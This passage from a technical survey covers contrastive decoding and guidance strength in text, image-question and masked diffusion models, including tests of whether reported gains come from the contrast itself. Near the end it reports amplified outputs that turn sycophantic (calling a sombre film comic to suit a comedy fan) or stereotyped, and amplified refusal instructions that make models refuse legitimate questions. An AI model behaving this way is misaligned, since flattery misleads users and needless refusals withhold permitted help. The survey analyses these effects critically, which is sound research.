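| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 |
| Conflict-aware | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |

Here a fixed strength of 1 failed even when the document was right and the model was wrong, which is the situation amplification was made for. Strict scoring is part of the reason, because excess strength damages the form of an answer as well as its content. When the answer was "Sudan", the amplified model copied out a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids, which counted as a miss. But a more lenient score based on shared words also fell, from 70.8 to 41.1.

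Amplification also had little left to correct. Jiang and colleagues define a correction mathematically as a case where the model already prefers the right answer when given the context, so no amplification (α = 0) is needed. Their definition excludes the World Cup example, where the model still prefers its old answer even with the document in the prompt. The other three models gave the right answer 87% to 91% of the time in this situation without amplification.

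For Llama 3 8B, slightly weakening every document (α = −0.25) beat ordinary generation in all three situations. But the same setting lowered Mistral 7B's score for corrections from 91.3% to 66.0%. The conflict-aware rule avoided most of that loss, scoring 88.0%. When the documents were false, it gave the right answer far more often than any earlier method for all four models, but still only 16% to 33% of the time. With no document at all, the models gave the right answer to those questions 72% to 94% of the time. The rule also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on Natural Questions from 60.4% to 48.4%. For the chat version of Llama 2 13B, it lowered the score for corrections by 17.8 points and raised the score for resisting false documents by 10.5.

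### Can the two predictions reveal a false document?

The adaptive methods use only entropy, divergence and the lead of the most likely token, and no rule based on these alone can reliably separate correct documents from false ones. Suppose a model is 90% sure that France has hosted the Summer Olympics twice, and an article from after the 2024 Games makes it 90% sure that the number is three. Suppose the same model is 90% sure that the capital of France is Paris, and a falsified article makes it 90% sure that it is Lyon. All three measures are the same in both cases, so the rule has to treat the two articles alike and will be wrong about one of them. The same would be true if the false claim were a user's mistaken opinion.

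A rule can still do better than chance, because models are more often right when they are confident. Jiang and colleagues found that comparing the confidence of the two runs separated helpful from misleading documents better than measuring how far the runs disagreed. Checking only whether the runs' most likely tokens differed was barely better than guessing. Confidence is a useful signal when a poor document leaves the model with low confidence or when the model never learned the answer, but a poor signal when a false document is convincing or when the model is confident in outdated information. Outdated information is a common reason for supplying a document.

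How far to trust a document therefore depends mostly on where it came from. A company whose chatbot answers from its own current manual can reasonably favour the manual every time, but a system that searches the open web can't favour every page it finds. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't account for a source's reliability or for whether pieces of evidence agree. A system would have to get that information from outside the two predictions, for example from the document's date and publisher or a second source.

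## Are the reported gains caused by the contrast itself?

A model may score better under amplification for reasons unrelated to the difference between the two runs. Amplification sharpens the prediction, can push every answer in the same direction, and is often combined with a plausibility mask, which changes the output by itself. Researchers have tested these explanations most thoroughly in models that answer questions about images. Those tests use the same formula, with a distorted image or instruction in the reference run.

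### Three rival explanations

Sharpening by itself makes sampled answers more accurate if the model's most likely answer is usually right. Researchers can isolate this effect by leaving out the division by the reference probabilities, or by tuning the ordinary model's temperature as carefully as α. Sharpening can also improve a score while making the text worse. When *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) sharpened a text model's predictions, scores based on likelihood improved steadily, but the text became less varied and less like real writing.

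A general push towards one answer can also raise accuracy. If a model says "no" too often, anything that makes "yes" more likely will fix more errors than it causes, even if it carries no information about the question. The control is to add the same constant to the gap between "yes" and "no" on every question. Another check, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) takes from signal-detection theory, uses the hit rate (how often the model says "yes" when it should) and the false-alarm rate (how often it says "yes" when it shouldn't):

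sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A general shift towards "yes" raises both rates but leaves the sensitivity roughly unchanged.

The mask can turn sampling into something close to greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model asked whether a photograph contains a cell phone. The model assigns "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The usual mask's cut-off here is 9.12%, so it removes "Yes" and the model always answers correctly. Sampling with the mask but without the contrast controls for this effect.

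Comparing two greedy runs rules out sharpening and the mask as causes of a gain, because neither can change which token is most likely. The comparison doesn't rule out a general push.

### Yes-or-no questions about images

Models that read images often describe objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds random noise to the image in the reference run. The noise should make the model rely more on what such scenes usually contain, so subtracting that run's predictions should remove the invented objects. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image clear and gives the reference run a misleading instruction, such as to act as a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID) gives the reference run only the parts of the image that receive the least attention inside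 the model.

The usual test is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in an image. The right answer is "yes" for half the questions (*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, 2026). For the other half, the absent object is chosen at random, because it is common in general ("popular"), or because it is likely in that kind of scene ("adversarial"), such as skis in a picture of a snowboarder.

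*Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) reprints the original VCD results, in which VCD raised the InstructBLIP model's F1 score from 80.4 to 83.7 with random objects and from 76.6 to 79.5 with adversarial ones. F1 combines the share of present objects that the model reports with the share of its reports that are right. But it tends to reward a push towards "yes", since always answering "yes" would score 67 on this test and always answering "no" would score zero.

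Yin and colleagues repeated the test with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives percentages for two collections of photographs, COCO and GQA. The hit and false-alarm rates can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, because the correct answer to half the questions is "yes".

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Answers "yes" | Hits | False alarms |
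|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Ordinary | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| GQA, adversarial | Ordinary | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

VCD made the model say "yes" more often on both COCO and GQA. This helped on COCO, where the model had said "no" too often, and hurt on GQA, where it had already said "yes" too often. Sensitivity fell from about 2.75 to 2.45 on COCO and barely changed on GQA (1.77 to 1.74), so VCD did not make the model better at telling present objects from absent ones.

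Subtracting the reference run, which uses a noisy image, makes "yes" more likely because that run favours "no". With the noisy image, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions and 41.3% of the GQA ones.

Yin and colleagues then tried two deliberately crude alternatives. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed near-ties to "yes". Across three models and the three kinds of COCO question, the near-tie rule beat VCD in all nine comparisons, and the added prompt beat SID in eight.

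With sampled answers to the GQA questions, the mask alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, and VCD with the mask raised it by 2.0. The paper attributes nearly all of the gain to the mask, but these figures suggest its share is about 70%. Greedy decoding did much better than either. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 75.1% with sampling, 76.3% with the mask, 76.4% with VCD and 80.9% with greedy decoding.

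### Following the answer through the layers

A correction for hallucination should push harder against "yes" when the object is absent. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this on 9,000 COCO questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B. They applied the model's final output step to each intermediate layer and recorded the yes/no margin (the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no"). They then subtracted one run's margin from the other's to get the contrast's push towards "yes".

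A simple classifier could tell from the model's activations at layer 8 whether the object was present. VCD's push was close to zero over the first twelve layers, peaked at layer 19 and then mostly faded. As the paper acknowledges, the late peak doesn't prove that the push is uninformed, because a change at layer 19 can still affect the answer.

The output layer gives better evidence. The ordinary model answered "yes" correctly 3,453 times and wrongly about 260 times. The table shows the average push for each group, in logits, and the probability that a wrong "yes" gets a smaller push than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns compare each method's accuracy with that of a constant equal to the method's average push.

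| Method | Push on wrong "yes" | Push on right "yes" | Probability | Accuracy | With a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +3.32 | +3.60 | 0.52 | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 | 0.64 | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 0.69 | 85.9% | 86.4% |

Ordinary greedy decoding scored 85.5%, and the best constant scored 86.9%. VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes", so increasing its strength would make those answers worse. To check that their test could detect a useful correction, the researchers built one to target absent objects, and it scored 0.88 on the probability measure.

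Bendre and colleagues conclude that the push is unrelated to hallucination for all three methods, but that conclusion is too strong for SID. In their data, hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in SID's push, but only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations, so this figure would be low even if the push were a fairly useful signal. They also compare a tuned constant with untuned SID. Adding a constant to SID and tuning it would show whether SID's extra information helps.

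They also ran the sampling controls on image captions. For Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, the share of captions with at least one invented object was 31.2% with sampling, 28.8% with VCD, 23.5% with the mask alone and 22.8% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also did best for the other two models. Keeping the mask but replacing VCD's shift with random noise of the same average and spread lowered LLaVA's rate from 57.2% to 51.4%.

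### Present and absent objects in direct competition

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate the effect of the contrast from a general push towards answering "yes". Each of its 2,000 main questions shows a COCO photograph and asks which one of five objects is in it. Of the four absent objects, one often appears alongside something in the picture, one fits the scene, one doesn't fit it and one is random. The researchers rotate the options through all five positions, so a preference for a particular letter cancels out.

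Before applying any mask, they measured the average shift of the present object minus the average shift of the absent objects. A positive result means the contrast favours the right answer. They also tested AvisC, whose reference run keeps only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71.1% of the questions correctly without contrast.

| Method | Average shift difference | Questions where positive | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
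|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD failed again, but the other three methods helped. SID corrected 288 wrong answers and made 81 right ones wrong, while AvisC corrected 255 and made only 15 wrong. The methods ranked in the same order on two other image collections. ICD was less dependable across models and lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP from 21.8% to 12.8%.

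CONCOR rules out a simple preference for "yes" as the explanation for the gain, but it doesn't rule out sharpening. Suppose the present object's logit is 2 above an absent one's in the ordinary run and 1 above it in the reference run. The contrast widens the gap to 3, which counts as favouring the right answer, but lowering the temperature would also widen the gap. Chen and colleagues drew all their answers at a temperature of 1, so part of the gain could come from sharpening. The losses for VCD and SID at α = 3 show that contrast can do more than sharpen. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much of AvisC's gain comes from the contrast.

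The same gap affects their POPE results. AvisC raised hits from 74.4% to 76.0% and cut false alarms from 8.1% to 7.0%. A general push toward one answer can't do both, so Chen and colleagues take this as genuine improvement. But Bendre and colleagues' counts for ordinary greedy decoding, with the same model on COCO questions, give 76.7% hits and 5.7% false alarms. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding may therefore help more than AvisC.

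AvisC's advantage also disappeared in longer descriptions. Invented objects made up 10.6% of the objects that LLaVA mentioned without contrast and 10.7% with AvisC, though SID lowered the share to 8.0%. One reason may be that using contrast early in a description affects the text that follows. When the researchers gave the ordinary model an opening written with AvisC, its hallucination rate for the continuation rose from 21.3% to 23.3%.

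### The case for contrast

Some newer papers report gains where a push towards "yes" should lower accuracy. *Instruction-Evidence Contrastive Dual-Stream Decoding for Grounded Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) reports its largest POPE gains, around 5% to 6%, on adversarial questions. But Yin and colleagues gained 5.8 points on such questions by switching from sampling to greedy decoding, so this result needs to be compared with a greedy baseline.

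*RSHallu* (2026), which tests models on aerial and satellite images, does make that comparison. Its method corrects the model's prediction using earlier layers instead of a distorted image. With greedy decoding, the method raised the GeoChat model's overall score from 0.405 to 0.431, so neither sharpening nor a mask alone can explain the gain. The method helped most consistently on questions about whether an object exists, where a general push could still contribute.

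*CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) combines several reference runs, including one with important words removed from the text. It reports a 20% improvement in caption hallucination scores and gains on six benchmarks. Making the model more likely to answer "yes" would be unlikely to help on such a wide range of tests.

Broad tests of older methods have been less favourable. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested VCD and five other methods on three models. VCD made captions more detailed, adding both real and invented objects. No method raised the average score on MMStar, a general test of visual understanding, for more than one model.

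### Which controls exist for text?

The problem with sampling applies equally to text. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance lowers entropy, as a lower temperature does. Mu and colleagues combined guidance with a mask in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), and separating their effects would require a run with the mask alone. The switch to greedy decoding may also explain why context-aware decoding's gain on news summaries disappeared in *AdaCAD*.

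*CoBit* (2026) compares guidance with a tuned temperature in a diffusion text model with 130 million parameters. The model's accuracy was 25.9% with neither. Guidance alone raised this to 28.0% at best, while lowering the temperature to 0.2 raised it to 31.9%. The best combination of the two reached only 30.6%. This is one small model, and the prompt was missing in only 10% of its training, so larger models may respond differently.

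Sharpening can't explain the gains on several of Sanchez and colleagues' benchmarks, because those benchmarks only compare the probabilities of given answers. It also can't explain the gains Dong and colleagues found, because they used greedy decoding. They also ruled out the prompt format as a cause.

In text, contrast can still produce a general push toward one answer when there are only a few possible answers. Kim and colleagues found that it made a model's answers to true-or-false questions more balanced, much as VCD did on COCO. Dong and colleagues' refusal test also has two outcomes, since the model either answers or refuses. If refusing an off-topic question counts as a hit and refusing a legitimate one as a false alarm, their figures for Llama give a sensitivity of 1.37 without amplification. With the default prompt as the reference, sensitivity falls to 0.87 at α = 1, so the extra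 refusals come from a general push to refuse. With the negative prompt as the reference, it rises to 1.95 at α = 1 and 2.10 at α = 3, so the model became better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Neither sharpening nor the mask can explain this improvement, because the test used greedy decoding.

Supplied documents differ from noisy images in that the planted answers in NQ-Swap vary from passage to passage, so no constant push could favour the right name on every question. A lower temperature would only reinforce the answers from memory that the model often preferred. The large gains on that test therefore probably come from the contrast between having the document and not having it.

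## What goes wrong when the difference is amplified too far?

Most of the gains so far came at strengths of 2 or less, and many scores fell at higher strengths. We would expect this from the amplification formula, which favours tokens that are more likely with the context than without it. At high strengths, this difference outweighs whether the tokens are likely at all.

### Probability moves to the largest shift

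For any two tokens A and B, the formula gives these odds:

new odds of A over B = ordinary odds of A over B × e^(α × (shift of A − shift of B))

If A has the larger shift, the second factor grows exponentially with α, so A eventually overtakes B no matter how unlikely A was at first. This happens when α equals the gap between their with-context log-probabilities divided by the gap between their shifts. In the four-token example, "Wow" overtakes "Oh" at a strength of about 1.02, and the junk token overtakes "Wow" at about 1.99.

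| Token | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 2, masked | α = 4, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| "Oh" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| "Wow" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| junk | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Sanchez and colleagues got a readable answer about Cambridge Analytica at α = 4, so few positions in real text can be as bad as this one, though a single bad position can spoil an answer.

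The last two columns use the plausibility mask, which drops any token whose with-context probability is less than a tenth of the highest. The mask removes the junk tokens but doesn't prevent exaggeration. An enthusiastic answer would ordinarily open with "Wow" one time in ten, but at α = 2 it does so almost three times in four. As α grows, the masked decoder settles on whichever surviving token has the largest shift. When the model has many reasonable options, that token can be quite unlikely, because it needs only a tenth of the most likely token's probability to survive. If the most likely token has a probability of 5%, tokens at 0.5% survive.

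There is strong evidence that junk is a real problem. Removing the mask ruined the text in the original contrastive decoding experiments and made many of Llama 2's answers meaningless in the *PromptCD* tests.

### Noise, lost variety and accumulated errors

Logarithms magnify small errors in small probabilities. If the reference run had given the junk token a probability of 0.00003 instead of 0.00001, the token's amplified probability at α = 2 would have been 0.08 instead of 0.43. Training does little to correct errors this small, because the token almost never appears in that position.

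The mask only partly solves the problem because it depends on the probabilities from the with-context run, not those from the reference run. Suppose a document mentions two people, and the model gives each name a probability of 0.3 with the document. Without it, the first name has a probability of one in a million and the second three in a million. At α = 1, the first name becomes three times as likely as the second, solely because of the difference between those two tiny probabilities. The evidence for this kind of failure is indirect, since the experiments without a mask show that rare tokens cause trouble but don't separate badly estimated probabilities from accurate ones.

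Amplification can increase the variety of a model's predictions before reducing it. In the masked example, entropy rises from 0.90 without amplification to 1.03 at α = 1, because "Oh" and "Wow" become about as likely as "The". It then drops to 0.65 at α = 2 and 0.34 at α = 3 as "Wow" takes most of the probability. The best evidence of lost variety in left-to-right text is the HumanEval result, in which guidance usually reduced the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

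Errors also build up over an answer. At α = 1 the junk token has a probability of 4%. If every position were like this one, a 20-token answer would have a 56% chance of containing junk, compared with 2% without amplification. Once a junk token appears, both runs have to continue a text that neither would have been likely to write, so their predictions and the difference between them become less reliable. Chen and colleagues' image captions offer some support, since an ordinary model invented slightly more objects after an opening written with contrast.

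### Overshoot in image models

Theorists have studied excess guidance most closely in image generation. *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) replaces images with points drawn from two round clouds on opposite sides of the origin. The diffusion process has to produce points from one of the clouds.

When each point had five numbers, guidance pushed the average point past the centre of the target cloud and bunched the points together. Their spread fell from 1.00 without guidance to 0.85 at a strength of 1.5 and 0.83 at a strength of 20. When each point had 200 numbers, the spread stayed at 1.00 even at a strength of 20.

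Guidance overshoots less in many dimensions because the shift it amplifies disappears earlier. The reference prediction averages over both clouds, weighted by how likely the current point is to belong to each. Once a point is clearly heading for the target cloud, this average is almost identical to the prediction for that cloud alone, so there is almost nothing left to amplify. In many dimensions the clouds are far apart, so this happens early, and the rest of the process carries the point to where it would have gone without guidance. In few dimensions the early push still affects the result. The relative overshoot is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so it should be roughly a sixth as large in 200 dimensions as in five.

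Real images consist of many thousands of numbers, so on this theory guidance should hardly change them. In practice it makes them clearer and less varied. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues assume a model with exact predictions and acknowledge that their theory can't explain why guidance helps real models. They suspect that errors in real models' predictions are part of the reason.

Having many parts, as images do, doesn't establish that long answers are safe. Part of the mechanism does carry over to text, where the shift also shrinks once the opening words reflect the context. But an image model adjusts the whole picture at every step and can undo an early push, whereas a left-to-right decoder never revises a token. The theory also requires well-separated clouds, and answers written with and without an instruction may share most of their wording. Finally, words don't lie along a line, so there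 is no average of "The" and "Wow" to overshoot. Excess guidance instead changes which words appear.

### Models that fill in masked text

Masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in no fixed order, are a closer match. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) works out exactly how guidance changes the output when the text is one or two tokens long.

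They assume that every text belongs to one of several classes and that the reference prediction is a true average over all of them, including the target class. For one token, the result is:

new probability ∝ p(token | class) × p(class | token)^α

Raising α shrinks the weight of any token that other classes also use, because such a token is weaker evidence of the target class. Its weight approaches zero as α grows without bound. Only tokens unique to the target class, for which p(class | token) = 1, keep their full weight.

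Suppose half of all answers are enthusiastic and half are sober. Enthusiastic answers open with "The", "Oh" or "Wow" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while sober answers always open with "The". Guidance towards enthusiasm at α = 2 changes the three probabilities to 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. As the strength increases further, "Oh" stays three times as likely as "Wow", because both are equally good evidence of enthusiasm. But "The" disappears, even though it is the most common opening of an enthusiastic answer, because sober answers use it even more often.

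If the reference were a true average over all texts, the ratios would also have a limit: the context could multiply a token's probability by at most one divided by the context's share of those texts. The junk token's ratio of 100 would be possible only if the context accounted for at most 1% of texts. In practice, the reference run uses the same network with the context deleted, and nothing keeps its tiny probabilities high enough to satisfy this limit. He, Rojas and Tao leave open whether guidance amplifies a model's errors.

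With two tokens, guidance in a masked model no longer produces the whole-text formula's distribution, because of the same normaliser, Z, as in left-to-right text. In the film-review example at α = 1, the masked model gives "Really superb" a probability of 0.58, compared with 0.49 for left-to-right guidance and 0.61 for the whole-text formula. The masked model comes closer to the formula because it sometimes fills in the second word first, and only "Really" can go before "superb".

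Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, found a fault that left-to-right guidance doesn't have. One existing version of guidance for masked diffusion models didn't divide by Z, so that factor made the model fill in blanks faster. Strong guidance then filled in too many of them early on, when there was little other text to go by. Changing one line of code fixes this. With LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, the fix raised accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems at every guidance strength tested.

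### What happens to LLaDA as the strength rises

*Commitment Before Realization* (August 2026) measures success and fluency separately at a range of strengths. The first number in each cell is the percentage of LLaDA's answers that satisfied a requirement, and the second is their perplexity under GPT-2, a rough measure of how unnatural the text is.

| Requirement | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
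|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use five given keywords | 32 / 38 | 65 / 30 | 66 / 36 | 62 / 50 | 60 / 110 |
| Keep to a set length | 33 / 255 | 88 / 121 | 79 / 125 | 81 / 257 | 57 / 1,364 |
| Express a set sentiment | 59 / 84 | 67 / 31 | 65 / 36 | 64 / 53 | 58 / 132 |

A strength of α = 0.5 improved both measures on all three tasks and produced nearly all of the gain in success. From α = 1 to α = 4, the text became much less natural while success stayed level or fell. A developer who checked only whether the answers contained the keywords would see a loss of six percentage points and miss the threefold rise in perplexity. On a task that forbids commas, success rose from 49% without guidance to 88% at α = 4, but the rise may not mean the model followed the instruction better, because garbled text can also avoid commas.

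The effect of guidance varies widely among the prompts in these averages. Over 13 tasks with 200 prompts each, 62% of prompts needed guidance to do well, 23% succeeded without it, and 4% failed at every strength. Another 9% did worse at α = 4 than without guidance and gained little or nothing at lower strengths.

Guidance can also fail at an ordinary strength if the reference run is poor. In *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, Jeon and Ham (2026) tested the standard version, which replaces the prompt with blanks in the reference run. LLaDA did worse on five of seven benchmarks, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. A later version, LLaDA-1.5, improved on five of the seven. Jeon and Ham point out that a blank is a signal for these models to predict a missing word, which is different from having no prompt. The shift may therefore include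 effects unrelated to the task in the prompt.

### Limiting or reshaping the shift

Capping a token's shift would limit the exaggeration more directly than the mask, which acts on the token's probability. If ratios in the four-token example were capped at 5, the probabilities at α = 2 would be 0.04 for "The", 0.55 for "Oh", 0.41 for "Wow" and 0.004 for the junk token. "Oh" would be the most likely token, and the junk would almost disappear without a mask. But a cap also weakens large shifts that are informative, such as that of a name that appears only in a supplied document. The ceiling for true averages suggests a principled value for the cap, but that ceiling depends on how common the context is, which developers rarely know.

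Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues suggest a different change for images, multiplying the guidance term by a power of its own size so that it fades faster as the two predictions converge. In the five-dimensional example, this kept the spread at about 0.91, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for ordinary guidance. In one image model, it improved FID from 2.29 to 1.93 and recall from 0.58 to 0.63. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images a model covers, fell slightly in one of the four models they tested. Guiding for only part of the process gave the first model an even better FID of 1.87.

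The same rule would probably work badly on a vocabulary of tokens. In the four-token example, the junk token accounts for three quarters of the squared size of the shift, so it would largely determine how strongly the rule guides all the other tokens.

### Guiding for only part of the answer

If the benefit of guidance comes early, turning it off afterwards would avoid some of the damage. *Commitment Before Realization* tested this by guiding LLaDA at α = 2 up to one of seven points in the process, then letting it finish with the prompt but without guidance. For each prompt, the paper looked for the earliest point at which guidance could stop with little loss.

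On the twelve tasks that had a stopping point, the median came between 16% and 42% of the way through. For keywords, length and sentiment, 55% to 78% of the positions were still blank then. Stopping there lowered success by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task, and raised it from 66.6% to 70.8% on sentiment. The text also became more natural on eleven of the twelve tasks. On the letter-frequency task, perplexity fell from 89 to 23.

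Early stopping is harder than these results suggest. Finding the stopping points took 336 trial runs per prompt, and many prompts had no safe point, so they kept guidance to the end and counted as no loss. The stopping points also worked less well on new runs of the same prompts, where average success was 72% with full guidance and 69% with early stopping. On the task with five keywords, success was 62% with full guidance and 54% with early stopping.

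Rojas and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse, with weak guidance early and strong guidance late. In their two-token theory, the final output mostly reflects the guidance applied near the end. Their image results were consistent with this, as rising schedules improved FID and falling ones made it worse. The two findings may be compatible, because FID depends on the variety across a collection of images, while a success rate depends only on whether each answer meets its requirement. Strong early guidance could push every answer towards the same few openings without making any answer fail.

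Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) directly compared schedules on text in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*. They also used LLaDA, and trained a small network to choose the strength during generation. The table again gives success in percent, then perplexity.

| Schedule | Use ten keywords | Shorten a sentence | Make a negative review positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed strength | 71.4 / 61 | 76.0 / 302 | 32.8 / 137 |
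| Steadily rising | 73.8 / 62 | 85.4 / 375 | 38.0 / 301 |
| Steadily falling | 66.2 / 89 | 65.6 / 397 | 27.0 / 99 |
| Highest in the middle | 73.8 / 65 | 78.0 / 295 | 38.6 / 163 |
| Learned | 74.6 / 56 | 92.8 / 206 | 40.2 / 110 |

The steadily rising schedule improved success on all three tasks but reduced fluency somewhat. Zhou and Van de Cruys describe falling schedules as doing the opposite, improving fluency but lowering success, but that holds only for sentiment. On the other two tasks, falling schedules were worse on both measures. The learned schedules did best overall, partly as expected, since their training rewarded the same qualities that the test measured, though on different prompts. Their shapes don't settle the argument about timing, because they peaked in the middle for keywords and length but fell steadily for sentiment, even though the hand-made falling schedule had the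 lowest success on that task.

Masked models also allow a repair that ordinary left-to-right decoding does not. For 396 prompts with failed answers, *Commitment Before Realization* turned three filled positions back into blanks partway through and let the guided model continue. Success rose from 23% to between 37% and 41%, depending on the method for choosing the positions. Many of the failures evidently came from mistakes that the model otherwise had to build on.

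For models that write from left to right, *Less is More* (2025) and *SPREG* (2026) use entropy to choose which tokens to guide. Earlier work cited in *SPREG* found that weaker guidance on confident tokens suppressed fewer valid continuations. When a model already predicts the end of "unicorn" with high confidence, guidance can improve little and could do harm. But a rule that guides only uncertain tokens will also leave confident mistakes in place, such as a prediction that Argentina has won two World Cups despite a document that lists three.

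## Does amplification produce caricature or sycophancy?

Amplified text can be fluent and still exaggerate the effect of its context. Amplifying a persona may produce a caricature, which overstates the subject's distinctive features and drops the ordinary ones. Amplifying a user's belief may produce sycophancy, where the model gives up an accurate answer in order to agree. The formula seems prone to producing both, because at high strengths it favours distinctive tokens over likely ones. But chat models often underplay a persona without amplification, and amplifying it can then make the imitation more accurate.

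### Amplifying what users say about themselves

He et al. tested Context Steering, which amplifies the effect of users' remarks about themselves, mostly on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They write the strength α as λ.

In their toddler example, the explanation of Newton's second law is formal at λ = −3, and at 0 it becomes "a super cool secret code" about pushing a toy car. At 1 the answer opens with "WOWZA!" and includes stage directions in which the speaker giggles and bounces the child. At 3 the speaker also chases a toy and shouts "TODDLER", and the printed excerpt contains more play than physics. The answer at 0 would already suit a small child, so the extra strength mostly added mannerisms.

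A less striking remark, "I got a D- in elementary school science", barely changed the ordinary answer, which works through a force of 10 newtons on a one-kilogram object. Amplification at λ = 1 made the remark's effect clear. The model reassured the user about the grade and promised to explain the law step by step.

In another example, the user enjoys comedies and asks about *Blade Runner 2049*, a sombre science-fiction film. The ordinary answer describes the film and mentions later that a comedy fan may not find it funny. At λ = 1 this caveat moves to the first sentence, so amplification initially makes the answer more candid. At λ = 2 the answer describes the film as having some dark humour. At λ = 3 it calls Jared Leto's "over-the-top and campy" delivery comic relief and lists humorous exchanges between the androids. He et al. present this as successful personalisation, but the model has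 distorted its description of the film to fit the user's taste. This didn't happen with a horror fan who asked about *Mad Max: Fury Road*. At λ = 3 that answer includes a pretend nervous glance around but still states that the film isn't strictly horror.

Amplification can also bring out stereotypes. Without it, a model explained Newton's law similarly to a user who said "I am a black person interested in science" and to one who said the same as a white person. At λ = 3, it gave the black user a calculation of the force a police officer would need to stop them, although the user had not mentioned police. It gave the white user a lecture on racial identity, followed by an example with a toy car. He et al. use this pair to show how amplification can expose a model's hidden bias.

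Amplifying the remark "I am weak in STEM" had a different side effect. In the amplified answer, instructions to learn Python, calculus and differential equations came before Newton's law. The reference run had no remark, so amplification probably strengthened STEM as a topic as well as the user's weakness in it.

### What the tests of Context Steering measured

He and colleagues asked 15 participants to rate how personalised 70 responses about films were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The responses covered 14 pairs of a film and a favourite genre, each at five strengths (λ) from −1 to 3. The correlation between λ and the ratings was 0.67, so people noticed the extra personalisation. Part of that correlation must come from the responses at λ = −1, which ignore the user's taste.

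The study didn't test whether more personalisation was better. Participants were also told they didn't have to consider whether a response was factually correct, so the passage about Leto's campy delivery could get full marks.

A separate test measured accuracy on OpenbookQA, the set of science questions, using as contexts "I am a middle school teacher", "Math is not real" and a passage from a novel. Accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3. This shows that amplifying an irrelevant remark does little damage to a model's knowledge, but it doesn't test sycophancy, because none of the contexts favoured a particular wrong answer.

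Numerical problems typically began at about λ = 4, although the limit varied with the prompt. In the printed examples from λ = 5 upwards, words run together and fragments of other text appear. At λ = 6.5, the model's answer about *Blade Runner 2049* is partly garbled but correctly denies that the film is a comedy, so increasing λ did not consistently produce false claims like those at λ = 3. He et al. print only one sample for each setting, and another sample might differ.

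In another experiment, the model received a user's past tweets and had to paraphrase a new message in that user's style. He and colleagues scored the output's overlap with the user's actual tweet, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.39 with the tweets at ordinary strength and fell to 0.36 when their influence was amplified (λ = 0.2). Weakening their influence (λ = −0.5) gave the best score, 0.42. Without the tweets, the score was 0.40, so they were already doing slight harm before any amplification, which He and colleagues attribute to irrelevant material in them. The lower score under amplification is therefore not clear evidence of caricature.

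Amplification can make a model apply a rule too strongly, just as it can make it caricature a person. He and colleagues amplified the instruction to treat people equally regardless of age (or another characteristic) on questions that invite stereotypes, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson in a short passage was uncomfortable using a phone. The models became more accurate when the passage didn't contain the answer, because they chose "unknown" more often, but less accurate when it did. He and colleagues suspect that the instruction obscured the relevant facts. The models may also have become generally too cautious, much as amplifying a refusal instruction against a default prompt made models refuse legitimate questions.

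### How to measure a caricature

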